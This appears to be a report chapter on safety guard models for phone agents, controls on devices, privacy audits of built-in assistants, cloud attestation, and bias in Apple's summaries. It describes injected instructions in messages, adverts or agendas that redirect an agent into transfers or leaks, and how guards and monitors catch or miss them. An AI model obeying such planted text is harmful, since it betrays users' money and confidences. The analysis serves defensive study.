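The cough detector experiment shows how to compare whole devices. A server sent the same recordings to an Android phone and an iPhone, and the researchers compared the outputs. A maker could do this with pictures or written requests on every type of device it supports, and repeat it after each update. It should store the raw scores as well as the verdicts, because the scores show which cases are so close to the cut-off that the next update might change the verdict. The test uses the maker's own material, so it doesn't require anyone's private pictures.

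The tests have to run on the devices themselves, because the drone experiment showed that testing a model on a Mac can estimate its overall score well and still mispredict particular decisions.

Replaying files doesn't test the camera, and Cidon and colleagues found that differences in how phones process and store photos mattered far more than differences in their processors. For a filter that checks pictures as a child takes them, the laboratory would also have to point each phone at the same scene. An auditor who buys the phones could also do this. She could find pictures for which the phones give different results without knowing the correct answer, but somebody would still have to decide which result was right.

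## Guard models that check an assistant's actions on the phone

Assistants can now operate a phone as well as answer questions on it. A phone agent takes a screenshot, proposes an action such as tapping or typing, and repeats this until the task is done. If it picks the wrong contact, it can send money to a stranger. A guard model is a separate, usually small model that checks whether another model's input, output or action is acceptable. It can block a mistaken action before the phone carries it out.

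Most guards for phone agents run on a company's servers, so they receive every screen, including private messages and medical records. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) trained a guard small enough to run on the phone.

### A $30 transfer, from screen to verdict

Suppose a user asks her agent to send $30 to Daniel. She doesn't give his number, so the agent looks it up in WhatsApp. Four steps later, it selects a recipient with a different number. The agent may have made an error, or it may have followed instructions in a message or advertisement on the screen.

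Before each action, the guard receives the user's request, the current screenshot and its text, the proposed action, and up to three earlier screenshots with the actions taken on them. It doesn't receive the agent's reasoning. By the time the agent selects the recipient, the WhatsApp screen has dropped out of this short history, so the guard also keeps a note, which it rewrites at every step. The note lists what the user has authorised, anything that conflicts with it, and which parts of the task are complete. Here it includes the last digits of Daniel's number and their source, WhatsApp.

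The guard then labels an action safe or unsafe and either allows or blocks it. It labels an action unsafe only if the action itself would do the harm, but it may block an action that comes before the harmful one. The table shows which answers Zhang and colleagues count as correct.

| Step | Proposed action | Is it unsafe? | Should the guard block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Read Daniel's number in WhatsApp | No | No |
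| 6 | Select a recipient with another number | No | It may |
| 7 | Enter $30 | No | It may |
| 8 | Tap "Send", which opens a confirmation | No, but "unsafe" is acceptable | It may |
| 9 | Tap "Confirm", which moves the money | Yes | It must |

Step 8 is handled differently because the screen doesn't show whether "Send" will ask for confirmation. If the guard blocks the transfer, it sends the agent the reason so the agent can go back and choose the right Daniel.

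A guard with a single label could stop the transfer early only by marking step 6 unsafe. Zhang and colleagues argue that this trains a guard to treat ordinary steps, such as opening an app, as unsafe, and so to block harmless tasks that include them.

The same rules apply to a private photo stored online. Opening its sharing panel is safe, but making the photo public without permission is a violation, even before anyone has the link. Deleting it without permission is also a violation, even if the user could recover it from the trash.

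### Whose rules the guard learned

Zhang and colleagues built a test environment of 32 apps, 22 of them imitations of products such as banking and messaging apps. Language models generated attacks, and an agent carried out the tasks. The apps recorded what each action changed, so the researchers could tell exactly which tap had, for example, transferred money.

The apps' records can't show whether the user would have objected, so the researchers had to decide what counts as permission. Under their rules, "do what Ella tells you" doesn't authorise a transfer to Ella. A user also can't authorise a sexually harassing text, even if she dictates the words and names the recipient. Many people would agree with both rules, but the rules are moral choices, and the second overrules the phone's owner.

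Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then acted as a teacher. Given detailed rules and worked examples, it wrote a note, its reasons and the two verdicts for each of 21,605 recorded steps. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, to produce the same answers from a much shorter set of general rules. The teacher's rules are in the published code, but the small model had to absorb the details into its weights. An auditor therefore has to test which rules this guard learned, whereas an ethical governor for a robot keeps its prohibitions in a list.

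Finally, the researchers let the small model practise and scored its answers. In the part of the score for blocking, the model gained 2 points for stopping a harmful action and lost 2 for letting it through. Where there was no reason to intervene, it gained 1 point for allowing an action and lost 1 for blocking it. Between the earliest point when a block was justified and the harmful action itself, either choice scored zero. A missed harm therefore counted twice as much as a needless interruption. This weighting is like the setting on a car's ethical knob, except that the owner can't adjust it.

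### Catches, misses and false alarms

The researchers tested the guard on 210 recorded tasks that each included at least one violation. Each task had a harmless version, usually with the same operation but a request that authorised it. The researchers counted a catch when the guard both classified the harmful action as unsafe and blocked it.

| Guard | Harms caught | Harms missed | Harmless tasks interrupted |
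|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 3.4% | 7.6% |
| Kimi-K2.6, in the cloud | 87.2% | 10.0% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.7% | 11.7% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B before training | 64.5% | 34.1% | 75.7% |
| MobileGrail after all training | 76.2% | 20.3% | 15.7% |
| MobileGrail, 4-bit version on a phone chip | 71.4% | 19.0% | 14.3% |

The catch and miss rates don't add up to 100% because the guard sometimes blocked a harmful action without calling it unsafe. The 4-bit version stopped 81% of harmful actions, including those blocks.

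Training greatly improved the small model, mostly by cutting the share of harmless tasks it interrupted from 75.7% to 15.7%. The fully trained guard also caught about the same share of harms on apps that were not in its training data (76.0%) as on familiar ones (76.7%). But it still missed about one harm in five, roughly six times as many as Gemini. That is a serious drawback, even with the gain in privacy, if a missed harm could empty someone's bank account.

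False alarms could be a bigger nuisance in daily use. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks, 10 of which would end in a violation. At its test rates, the 4-bit version would stop about 8 of the 10 and interrupt about 142 of the 990 harmless tasks, so only about one interruption in 19 would be justified. The proportion in daily use is probably better, because the harmless tasks in the test were deliberately close to violations, while ordinary requests such as checking the weather should rarely trigger a false alarm.

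In a live test on another set of 110 tasks, the guard monitored an agent as it worked. Fully successful attacks fell from 13 to 3. Completed tasks rose from 48 to 58 because the agent could use the guard's feedback to return to what the user wanted. Partly successful attacks rose from 12 to 18, since an attack that the guard interrupts halfway counts as partly successful. These results are encouraging, but the tasks were simulated, and nobody has yet reported how the guard performs on phones in everyday use.

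### Time, memory and the agent itself

On a test device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite, a fast phone chip, the 4-bit guard typically took 4.7 seconds to judge an action and used 3.67 gibibytes of memory. That was slightly faster than Gemini, which took 5.1 seconds over the network. Both are slow, since nine checks at the local guard's average of 5.07 seconds would add about 46 seconds to the transfer.

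The timed version writes shorter reasons than the one that caught 76.2% of harms, did not go through the final round of training, and is quantized, meaning its weights are stored with fewer bits. Quantization changed its overall rates only modestly, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how many individual verdicts it changed.

The agent is a larger problem for privacy. The one in the live test had 27 billion weights, which would take up about 15 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, too much for most phones. If the agent runs on a server, its operator receives the user's screens even when the guard runs on the phone. A local guard saves the user from sharing them with a second company, but they would stay entirely private only if the agent ran on the phone too.

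### A guard that gives no reasons

MobileGrail writes out its reasons before each verdict, which takes up much of its running time. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) asks whether this step makes a guard more accurate. The study covers guards that moderate text and introduces LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million weights that gives only a verdict.

Na measured accuracy with F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the guard flags:

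F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

LeanGuard's average F1 was 82.90% across three tasks: detecting harmful requests, detecting harmful replies, and identifying whether a reply refuses. GuardReasoner-1B, a reasoning guard about three times as large, scored 82.05%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful messages that are flagged. If 100 messages are harmful and a guard flags 90 messages, 75 of them correctly, its precision is 83%, its recall 75%, and its F1 79%.

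That comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two guards have different designs and LeanGuard's underlying model is newer. Na therefore trained two versions of one Llama model with the same examples, training method and number of passes through the data. One version learned to write reasons and then a verdict, and the other learned to write only the verdict. They scored 81.35% and 81.42% respectively, too small a difference to be meaningful. Writing out reasons apparently didn't improve accuracy for this kind of moderation.

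Na estimates that LeanGuard needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning guard, which has to generate around a hundred tokens (word fragments). The estimate assumes that the reasoning guard processes the whole input again for every token. Software normally stores earlier results to avoid this, so the saving in computation is probably much smaller. The reasoning guard still has to generate its tokens one at a time, and that delay matters for a robot that must act at once.

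LeanGuard also did better when false alarms had to be rare. With a cut-off that flagged only 1% of harmless messages, it caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, compared with 10.1% for the reasoning guard. It still missed more than half of them, so a phone maker that wants very few false alarms would have to accept many misses.

MobileGrail may still benefit from giving reasons. LeanGuard judges a short text by itself, while a guard for Daniel's transfer has to compare a recipient with a number from several screens earlier. Na expects reasoning to help more with tasks that take several steps. Zhang and colleagues found that shortening the reasons barely changed how many harms their guard caught at full precision (72.8%, against 71.4% with long reasons), but the guard interrupted 18.1% of harmless tasks instead of 14.3%. They didn't test a version that gave no reasons.

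### What a stated reason is worth

A verdict without reasons is also more private, because a log of reasons can reveal much more about the user than a log of scores and labels. For example, one sample reason that Zhang and colleagues published includes a landlord's email address, a roommate's phone number and a payment of $1,500.

But a parent, a bank or a court couldn't tell from the word "harmful" why the phone blocked a payment. Na accepts that written reasons are useful for auditing even if they don't improve the verdict, and suggests generating them only when someone asks for them. That would save time, but the guard would write the explanation after the event, and it might have little to do with how the guard reached its verdict.

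Reasons written before the verdict may have the same weakness. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasons again, the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Na also measured the model's internal activity during writing and found that the signal for "harmful" was about as strong near the start as at the end, which suggests that the model had reached its verdict before it gave its reasons.

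The rewriting test is weak evidence, because a model that writes new reasons may just be repeating a sound argument. The internal measurements are more persuasive, but an early verdict doesn't make the reasons false. A guard could detect the wrong phone number immediately and then describe the mismatch correctly. An auditor can't tell from the text whether that happened. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI models while they run, similarly notes that major providers already let customers see a model's reasoning or a summary of it, but current evidence doesn't show that this text reflects how the model reached its answer.

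An auditor can get better evidence than the guard's own explanations by changing one fact and checking whether the verdict changes. Zhang and colleagues did this with 35 pairs of actions that were the same except that the user had authorised only one of them. Their guard blocked the unauthorised action and allowed the authorised one in 22 pairs. A version trained without the part of the note on what the user had authorised did so in only 7. The guard was therefore using the authorisation at least much of the time.

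An investigator looking into a particular incident may find the note more useful than the reasons, because they could compare "Daniel's number, from WhatsApp" with the WhatsApp screen and see whether the guard had recorded it correctly. But the guard replaces this part of the note at every step, so the phone would have to save copies, which would be as private as the reasons.

### Several checks around one small model

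LiteLMGuard, which Kalyan Nakka and colleagues published in December 2025, is a lightweight guard for small language models that answer questions on the device. It is meant to deal with weaknesses that quantization can introduce. It checks the text of a prompt rather than an agent's actions.

Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026), in *SAFESHIELD*, put checks both before and after a model with 4 billion weights. Their system makes four decisions for each request:

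- whether to admit it
- how to handle it, for example with special instructions if the user may be at risk of self-harm
- whether the available documents contain enough evidence for an answer
- whether to release the answer

On 400 test prompts, half of them harmful, the system blocked 88.0% of the harmful ones, while the model alone refused 69.0%. The system also blocked 10.5% of the harmless prompts, compared with 1.5% for the model alone.

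The four decisions depend on each other. When Zhou and colleagues let the system record its rejections without enforcing them, it stopped 54.0% of harmful requests instead of 81.5%. When they hid the retrieved documents from the final check, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. A company could therefore install every check and still have a poor guard if it connected them badly.

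The system saves each decision in a "Decision Trace", which records the rule or score behind it, the evidence consulted and the outcome. In one example, the trace shows which rule blocked a request for bomb-making instructions. This is more reliable than a model's own explanation, because the software blocked the request by applying that rule. When a classifier made the decision, the trace can record only its verdict or score as the reason.

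The trace also includes requests that the system allowed, such as a question about the capital of France. An auditor could check these for requests the system should have blocked. But a complete trace on a phone would record everything its owner had asked.

### Singapore's central guard

The Singapore government runs a guard model as a central service. *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a text classifier that developers of public services can add to their applications through AI Guardian, a government platform. The team built it because people in Singapore often mix English, Chinese and Malay in one sentence, with slang that foreign guards don't recognise. On one benchmark in Singlish, the local mixture, LionGuard 2 had an F1 of 88.1%, compared with 69.6% for the best of the other commercial and open guards tested. It scored much lower on Tamil, at 66.6%.

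Most of the difference came from local data. The same design averaged 80.3% when the team trained it on Singaporean comments alone and 45.3% when they used only public English datasets.

Suppose a new insult for an ethnic group spreads online. The operator of a central service can notice it in incoming texts, label some examples and retrain the classifier in under two minutes. Every service that uses the platform can then get the new version immediately. A phone maker that receives no texts might not hear about the insult for months, and some phones would keep the old guard model long after an update was released. Central operation makes this faster response possible, but in 2025 Tan and colleagues described continuous monitoring and retraining as something they planned to do, not as current practice.

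The service has to process what people write and depends on a foreign company. LionGuard 2's classifier is only 3.2 megabytes and would easily fit on a phone. But it relies on a closed OpenAI model to turn text into numerical summaries, and the team would probably have to retrain it if OpenAI changed that model. The open models that Tan and colleagues tried as replacements scored no more than 61.4% on the Singlish benchmark, so moving this guard onto phones would currently mean giving up much of the accuracy on local language that justified building it.

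### Controls on hardware the developer doesn't control

Ansari lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it runs, and finds that large providers already sell or use the basic technology for fifteen of them. The ratings are largely one author's judgement, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. They apply to commercial providers' services. Ansari treats a model on a consumer's machine as a gap in coverage, and notes that such a model has no shared monitoring if nothing connects it to a supervisor.

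The right-hand column below is an inference from how each control works, not one of Ansari's ratings.

| Control | On a provider's server | On a device that someone else controls |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing requests to an account | In use | Lost, unless the device reports them |
| Limiting the number of requests | In use | Up to whoever runs the device |
| Filtering answers | In use | Possible, but the person in control can remove the filter |
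| Restricting an agent's actions | In use | Possible, and stronger if the operating system enforces it |
| Suspending a model | In use | Works only if the device accepts the instruction |
| Proving which model ran | Needs more integration | Needs secure hardware in the device |

Ansari rates thirteen of the twenty controls as adequate against a user with few resources, but this rating assumes that someone other than the user operates the model. A person who runs an open model on her own computer is both user and operator, and she can retrain it. Ansari finds that retraining can defeat safeguards inside a model, while controls outside it may still work.

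Phones fall between a provider's server and a home computer in how centrally they are controlled. The developer of an assistant doesn't control the phone, but the company behind the operating system decides much of what apps may do. That company could require every agent to submit its actions to a guard model that the agent can't switch off. The bank is outside the phone, so it can still ask Daniel's friend to confirm the recipient before moving the $30, regardless of the guard's output.

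## Assistants built into the operating system: what outsiders can verify

The maker of an operating system can require other companies' agents to submit their actions to a guard, but no outsider can require this of the maker's own assistant. Apple, Google and Microsoft build language models into their operating systems, and these models can draw on mail, calendars and whatever is on the screen. Outsiders can only read what the companies publish, test their own devices, and rely on users to notice mistakes.

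### What a local assistant can still expose

Suppose Priya asks the assistant on her work laptop to prepare her for a meeting and draft a follow-up email. The task needs one calendar entry, a folder of documents and a few work messages, and a model on the laptop could do it without contacting a server. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, by Jonghyun Chung and Sanket Badhe, uses a similar case to show why running the model locally wouldn't be enough to protect her privacy.

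Her personal mail includes a message about her upcoming medical leave. If the assistant searches all her mail, it can mention the leave in an email to a client, even though the model runs entirely on her laptop. The assistant might also infer an illness from a run of hospital appointments and save the inference. If she later deletes the appointments, the inference may remain, along with any summary or search index the assistant built from them.

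Other people can exploit the assistant's access too. An agenda from an outside supplier might include a line telling the assistant to send a confidential note to the supplier's address, and an assistant that treats the text it reads as instructions could send the note. An abusive partner who knows the password to a shared laptop could search the assistant's history, and an employer's administrator might read its logs on a managed laptop.

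Finally, the assistant may send hard requests to a server, either from the start or after an update, and Priya may not know it.

### An audit of four products

Chung and Badhe used the companies' public documents to assess four products:

- Apple Foundation Models, through which an app can use the language model on an Apple device (in its text-only version of 2025)
- Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers for requests that are too demanding for the device
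- Android AICore, which runs Google's small model Gemini Nano on phones
- Microsoft Recall, which saves snapshots of a Windows user's screen and makes them searchable

Chung and Badhe rated each product on five dimensions: which data it can use, whether it keeps different parts of a person's life apart, what it stores, how it handles tools and fallback to other systems, and who is responsible for it when it changes. A 0 requires evidence that a safeguard is missing. A 1 means a general promise or a broad setting, and a 2 means a safeguard specific to the feature. A 3 requires an enforced safeguard that has passed tests, including tests after updates. When the documents didn't contain enough information to choose a score, they recorded "undetermined" instead of a 0.

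| Product | Data access | Separation of contexts | Memory | Tools and fallback | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Foundation Models | 1 | 1 | 1 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Private Cloud Compute | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |
| Android AICore | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Microsoft Recall | 1 | 1 | 2 | Undetermined | 1 |

A separate grade, from E1 to E4, shows the strength of the evidence. E1 is a promise in a policy, and E2 is a design or setting that someone can inspect. E3 is a record of the system running or a completed outside evaluation. E4 is a full set of tests, including attempts to break the safeguard. Almost all the evidence was E2. No product could score 3, because that requires E4.

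Private Cloud Compute and Recall have identical rows in the table, and both score 2 on memory, but for very different reasons. Apple promises that its servers keep nothing, while Microsoft lists what Recall keeps and for how long. One Recall snapshot can produce recognised text, a numerical index entry and a summary. To check that deletion works, an auditor would have to delete a snapshot and look for each of these.

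The undetermined column matters most for Priya, because it covers the moment when her information leaves the assistant. For example, Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses snapshots without using the cloud, but Recall also makes separate requests for information about websites. It wasn't clear from the documents whether users get adequate notice of these requests. To settle such a question, a company would have to specify what triggers a notice, who sees it and when, and what kind of data is sent where, then produce a record of the notice appearing.

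Chung and Badhe did not test any devices or take any software apart, so "undetermined" is a finding about the documents, and the products may be better or worse than it suggests. Both work for Google, which makes AICore, although they used only public sources and say the audit isn't an official company assessment. They also left out Google's private cloud service, so the table can't support a comparison between the companies.

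As a check, one author and a Google colleague separately coded 20 items and agreed on 19. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 12 of the items belonged to dimensions where every product got the same label. They disagreed on AICore's accountability, which the author scored 1 and the colleague marked undetermined. The published table uses the colleague's less favourable label.

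### Where a request goes

*Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence about Apple. The researchers took apart the software on a Mac and confirmed on an iPhone that it worked the same way. A background program determines whether a request goes to the cloud, and the user isn't notified. There is no setting to allow only local models.

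On the Mac that Dittmar and colleagues tested, proofreading and rewriting a text stayed on the device, while summarising one required the server. According to their list of features, the Mac also makes the automatic inbox previews itself, and only full email summaries and suggested replies use the cloud. The list doesn't support their statement that all of a user's emails go to Apple's servers once Apple Intelligence is on.

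Chung and Badhe give a score of 0 only when there is evidence of undisclosed tool use or routing. Apple discloses that it sends harder requests to its servers, so a 0 would probably be too harsh. But someone who asks for a summary of a private letter doesn't learn beforehand where the summary will be made. Apple lets users export a report that can show where a request went, but only after it has been sent.

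### Comparing one release with the next

An audit of documents goes out of date when the software changes, so Chung and Badhe also propose a small record that devices in a managed fleet, such as a company's laptops, could send to a central analyst. The record contains no messages, screenshots or inferred facts. The right-hand column below gives an invented example.

| Group | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
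| Comparable devices | Feature, region, policy version, type of task, test | Meeting assistant, Germany, policy 7, follow-up email, test 12 |
| Release | Build of the system or model | N+1 |
| Event | Event number, type, recipient token, reference to a stored record | 5081, data sent, token c3, record 77 |
| Coverage | Observed, missing or not collected | Observed |

The recipient token stands in for the name of whoever received the data. Ordinary hashing would be a poor way to make it, because an analyst could hash every address in the company directory and look for a match. The proposed token is a keyed hash:

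token = HMAC(key, recipient, comparison period)

HMAC is a standard function that combines data with a secret key to produce a token. Each recipient keeps the same token throughout a comparison period, so the analyst can count events without knowing the recipient's name. Only the system that holds the key could test a guess about which recipient a token represents. The system changes the key for the next period so that no one can follow a recipient from one period to another.

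Suppose a company runs the same test task once on each of 2,000 laptops, half with build N and half with build N+1. Region and policy are also the same for both halves.

| | Build N | Build N+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops expected to report | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Laptops that reported | 960 | 900 |
| Recipient tokens seen | a1, b2 | a1, b2, c3 |
| Events that sent data to c3 | 0 | 300 |
| Events with a matching notice to the user | – | 210 |
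| Review of the new route | – | None on file |

The reviewer first looks for tokens that appear only in N+1 and finds c3. She then uses the event numbers to match the 300 events to notices. 90 events have none, so the disclosure rate for this route is 210/300, or 70%. She also searches the change reviews for this feature and build and finds that nobody approved the new route. Without reading any messages, she has found that an update started sending data somewhere new, that 90 users apparently got no notice, and that the company's review process missed the change.

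Of the 1,000 laptops on N+1, 90 are known to have sent data without notice, and another 100 didn't report. If the reviewer counted the 100 that didn't report as safe, she would get a rate of 9%. But all of them could have sent data without notice too, so the true rate is anywhere from 9% to 19%. For this reason, Chung and Badhe want missing reports to be recorded as missing. Otherwise, a fault that also crashes the reporting software would look like an improvement.

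Both builds have to fall in the same comparison period, because a new key would make every recipient look new. The reports leave out any group of devices below a minimum size, since "the Lisbon office on policy 7" might be two people. This protects those people, but it also hides a fault that affects only the Lisbon office. The events describe what happened on a device without the noise that randomised response would add to each answer, so the company still has to guard them carefully.

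The comparison is much less useful for judging the content of a decision. If the assistant put Priya's medical leave into an email to a client she writes to every week, the token would be familiar and the notice would be in order. An investigator could follow the reference to a stored record, if one existed and she had permission. Chung and Badhe haven't collected events from devices, so it is unknown how many real problems the method would find or false alarms it would raise.

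### Apple's middle course

A company can change the software on its servers at any time, and users normally can't tell. Private Cloud Compute is Apple's attempt to make a server about as trustworthy as a phone. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early assessment by a security firm, called the design "exceptional" but noted that the server must still process unencrypted data. Methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for large language models.

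Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the system handles a request:

1. Each server presents an attestation, which includes a measurement (a cryptographic fingerprint) of all the code it can run.
2. The phone checks that the measurement appears in a public log. Apple can add entries to the log but can't remove one without detection.
3. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed this check can read it.
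4. A relay run by another company forwards the request and hides the phone's internet address.
5. The server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The servers have no remote login for administrators and no general-purpose logging. They generate new storage keys whenever they restart, so nobody can read data left on the disk. Apple publishes the software for inspection within 90 days of recording it in a log, or sooner if relevant updates come out. A faulty version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it, but its entry would stay in the log.

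Researchers can run the published software in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple pays for reports of serious flaws and has released part of the source code. But Dittmar and colleagues point out that the builds aren't reproducible, so nobody outside Apple can compile the source and confirm that the result matches the published program.

A phone uses single-use tokens to prove that it may use the service, and it obtains them with a longer-lived token. According to the source code, the server checks the signature on the longer-lived token. But when the researchers overwrote that signature with zeros, the server still accepted the token, so the check was apparently switched off. They could also use a "single-use" token between two and five times.

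Neither fault let the researchers read anyone's requests, and an attacker would still need a valid single-use token. A third weakness is closer to a privacy problem, because a server that processes a request receives enough information to link requests from the same device. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Since June 2026 the system has also run on Google's servers with Nvidia chips. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. For components that could leak data, attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers, so one dishonest chip maker couldn't fake it. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer. Dittmar and colleagues finished their measurements in March, so their results don't cover this version.

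### Google's version

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. In a document also titled *Private AI Compute*, Google promises that sensitive data remains accessible to the user and "no one else, not even Google". Google commissioned an outside review from the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days on it. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee but not against Google acting as a whole.

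The reason is that an Apple device checks the server's measurement itself, while a phone using Google's service relies on Google to check the attestation. The phone encrypts its request with a key built into its software, and a Google system holds the matching secret key. That system decrypts the request only for a server approved by Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing its computers, which has checked the server's attestation. If Google made Borg Prime approve a modified server, the phone could not detect this.

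Anderson and colleagues consider some trust in the chip maker unavoidable, since it could always add a hidden way to copy data. The same reasoning applies to Apple's own chips.

| | Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Google's Private AI Compute at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the server's software | The user's device | Borg Prime |
| What the company publishes | Fingerprints, the programs themselves and some source code | Fingerprints of the programs |
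| What happens to the request | Deleted after the answer | Kept in working memory for as short a time as possible |
| What the user can see | A report on past requests | Entries in a Pixel phone's network log |

The reviewers also found that someone watching the timing of traffic might be able to identify a user under particular conditions. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google said the large number of simultaneous users makes it harder still. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD technology that isolates some of the servers. Google described the review as a first step and promised deeper independent checks.

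Such reviews can find serious faults. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues in a comparable service from Meta, eight of them high-severity. One was that nothing guaranteed an attestation was recent, so in principle a server could present a genuine attestation from before someone altered its software.

### The right software can give the wrong answer

Attestation can prove that an approved program handled Priya's request, but not that the program handled it well. If the approved model turns "the board may dismiss the director" into "the board has dismissed the director", the attestation will still be valid.

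Apple's model has no public chat window, so Dittmar and colleagues disabled security features on a Mac to ask it their own questions. They gave Apple's model, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill one group unless someone diverts it towards another. The four models disagreed on 14 of the versions.

When the choice was between five lobsters and a cat named Henry, all four models let the lobsters die. When the cat was named Catzilla, only Apple's model diverted the trolley and killed the cat. These two answers show that an irrelevant detail can change a verdict without any change in the software, but answers about a cartoonish scenario are weak evidence of how the model makes decisions in general.

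A test with job applications is closer to real use. Given identical CVs under different names, the model responded that it couldn't choose. When the researchers forced it to choose, it always picked the first candidate. They saw this as an improvement on the racial bias Bloomberg had found in ChatGPT. But if an employer listed applicants alphabetically, the model would always favour the same end of the alphabet.

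Google's service screens answers on moral grounds inside the protected servers. Before an answer returns to the phone, a separate group of servers checks that it follows Google's policies and doesn't include copyrighted material. The NCC Group review examined whether these servers keep data private, but a security review can't determine whether they block the right answers.

Apple designed its private servers not to keep requests or answers. A user who receives a bad summary can save it and complain, but Apple can't search past requests to see how many other people received a similar one. This design would also be hard to reconcile with the logging duties that the EU's AI Act places on high-risk systems.

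Attestation helps an auditor establish which version was running. If she tests a server model and knows its measurement, she can apply her results to every request that went to a server with the same measurement. She still needs a way to send the model test questions. Apple announced in June 2026 that developers could choose Private Cloud Compute for their own apps, so future auditors may not need to disable a Mac's security to send them.

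### False headlines on the lock screen

Apple's best-known mistake with built-in AI happened on the device. In late 2024, Apple Intelligence began summarising notifications, including those from news apps. Such a summary is an ethical decision in a modest sense, because software selects what a reader sees in place of the publisher's words, and the result can accuse a real person of wrongdoing.

The BBC complained in December that the feature had misrepresented its news. Willison (2024), a software developer, described another case that the journalist Ken Schwencke had spotted. The *New York Times* had sent a headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and the phone shortened it to "Netanyahu arrested". Willison concluded that it was irresponsible to let a language model summarise headlines without human review. On a phone, that review would require someone to read the owner's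 notifications.

Screenshots provided the record that was otherwise missing. Publishers were also unusually well placed to complain, because they knew the original wording of their headlines. If a phone misrepresents a message from someone's sister, only the two of them can discover the error, and they may blame each other rather than the phone.

Apple made the correction centrally. According to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*, it switched off notification summaries for news and entertainment apps in iOS 18.3, in mid-January 2025. Apple could do this without knowing how often the summaries were wrong or which phones had shown the errors. But the update also removed every accurate news summary, and it only worked on phones that installed it.

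The summaries returned in test versions of iOS 26 that summer. Pixel Envy's *Apple Intelligence News Summaries Are Back in the Fourth Beta Builds* reports that users now had to choose whether to turn them on for news apps, and saw a red warning that summarising "may change the meaning of the original headlines". The warning is accurate, but readers still have to find the errors themselves. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported more strange results.

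### Testing the summaries for bias

Screenshots reveal striking errors, but a systematic bias may not be visible in any single summary. In February 2026 the non-profit group AI Forensics published a test of the model on Apple devices. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, the group accessed the model through the framework that Apple offers to app developers, so it didn't need Apple's permission or anyone's messages.

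AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports three experiments. In the first, the model summarised 200 invented news stories. It mentioned the main character's ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the character was White, 64% when the character was Black, and over 80% when the character was Hispanic or Asian.

The next experiment used 70,000 short texts about two people at work, in which it was unclear whom "he" or "she" meant. The summaries should have left this open, but 77% of them linked the pronoun to one of the two professions, and 67% of those choices followed a gender stereotype. So about 52% of all the summaries followed the stereotype, 25% linked the pronoun to the less stereotypical person, and 23% left the question open.

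In about 135 of 900 other ambiguous scenes (15%), the model added a connection that wasn't in the text, and 72% of these additions followed a stereotype. Gemma3-1B, an open Google model about a third of the size, added connections in only 6% of cases, so Apple can't attribute the problem simply to the small size of models that fit on a phone.

AppleInsider's *Apple's AI summaries include racial, gender biases* stresses that the test texts were deliberately ambiguous. Real messages usually come from someone the reader knows and often include a name, so such errors are probably rarer in daily use. The developer framework may also process text differently from the notification feature, even with the same underlying model.

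In June 2026 Apple announced a new generation of models, built with technology from Google's Gemini, for its devices and servers. The bias figures describe the older model. AI Forensics or anyone else with access to the framework could run the same texts through the new one and compare the results.
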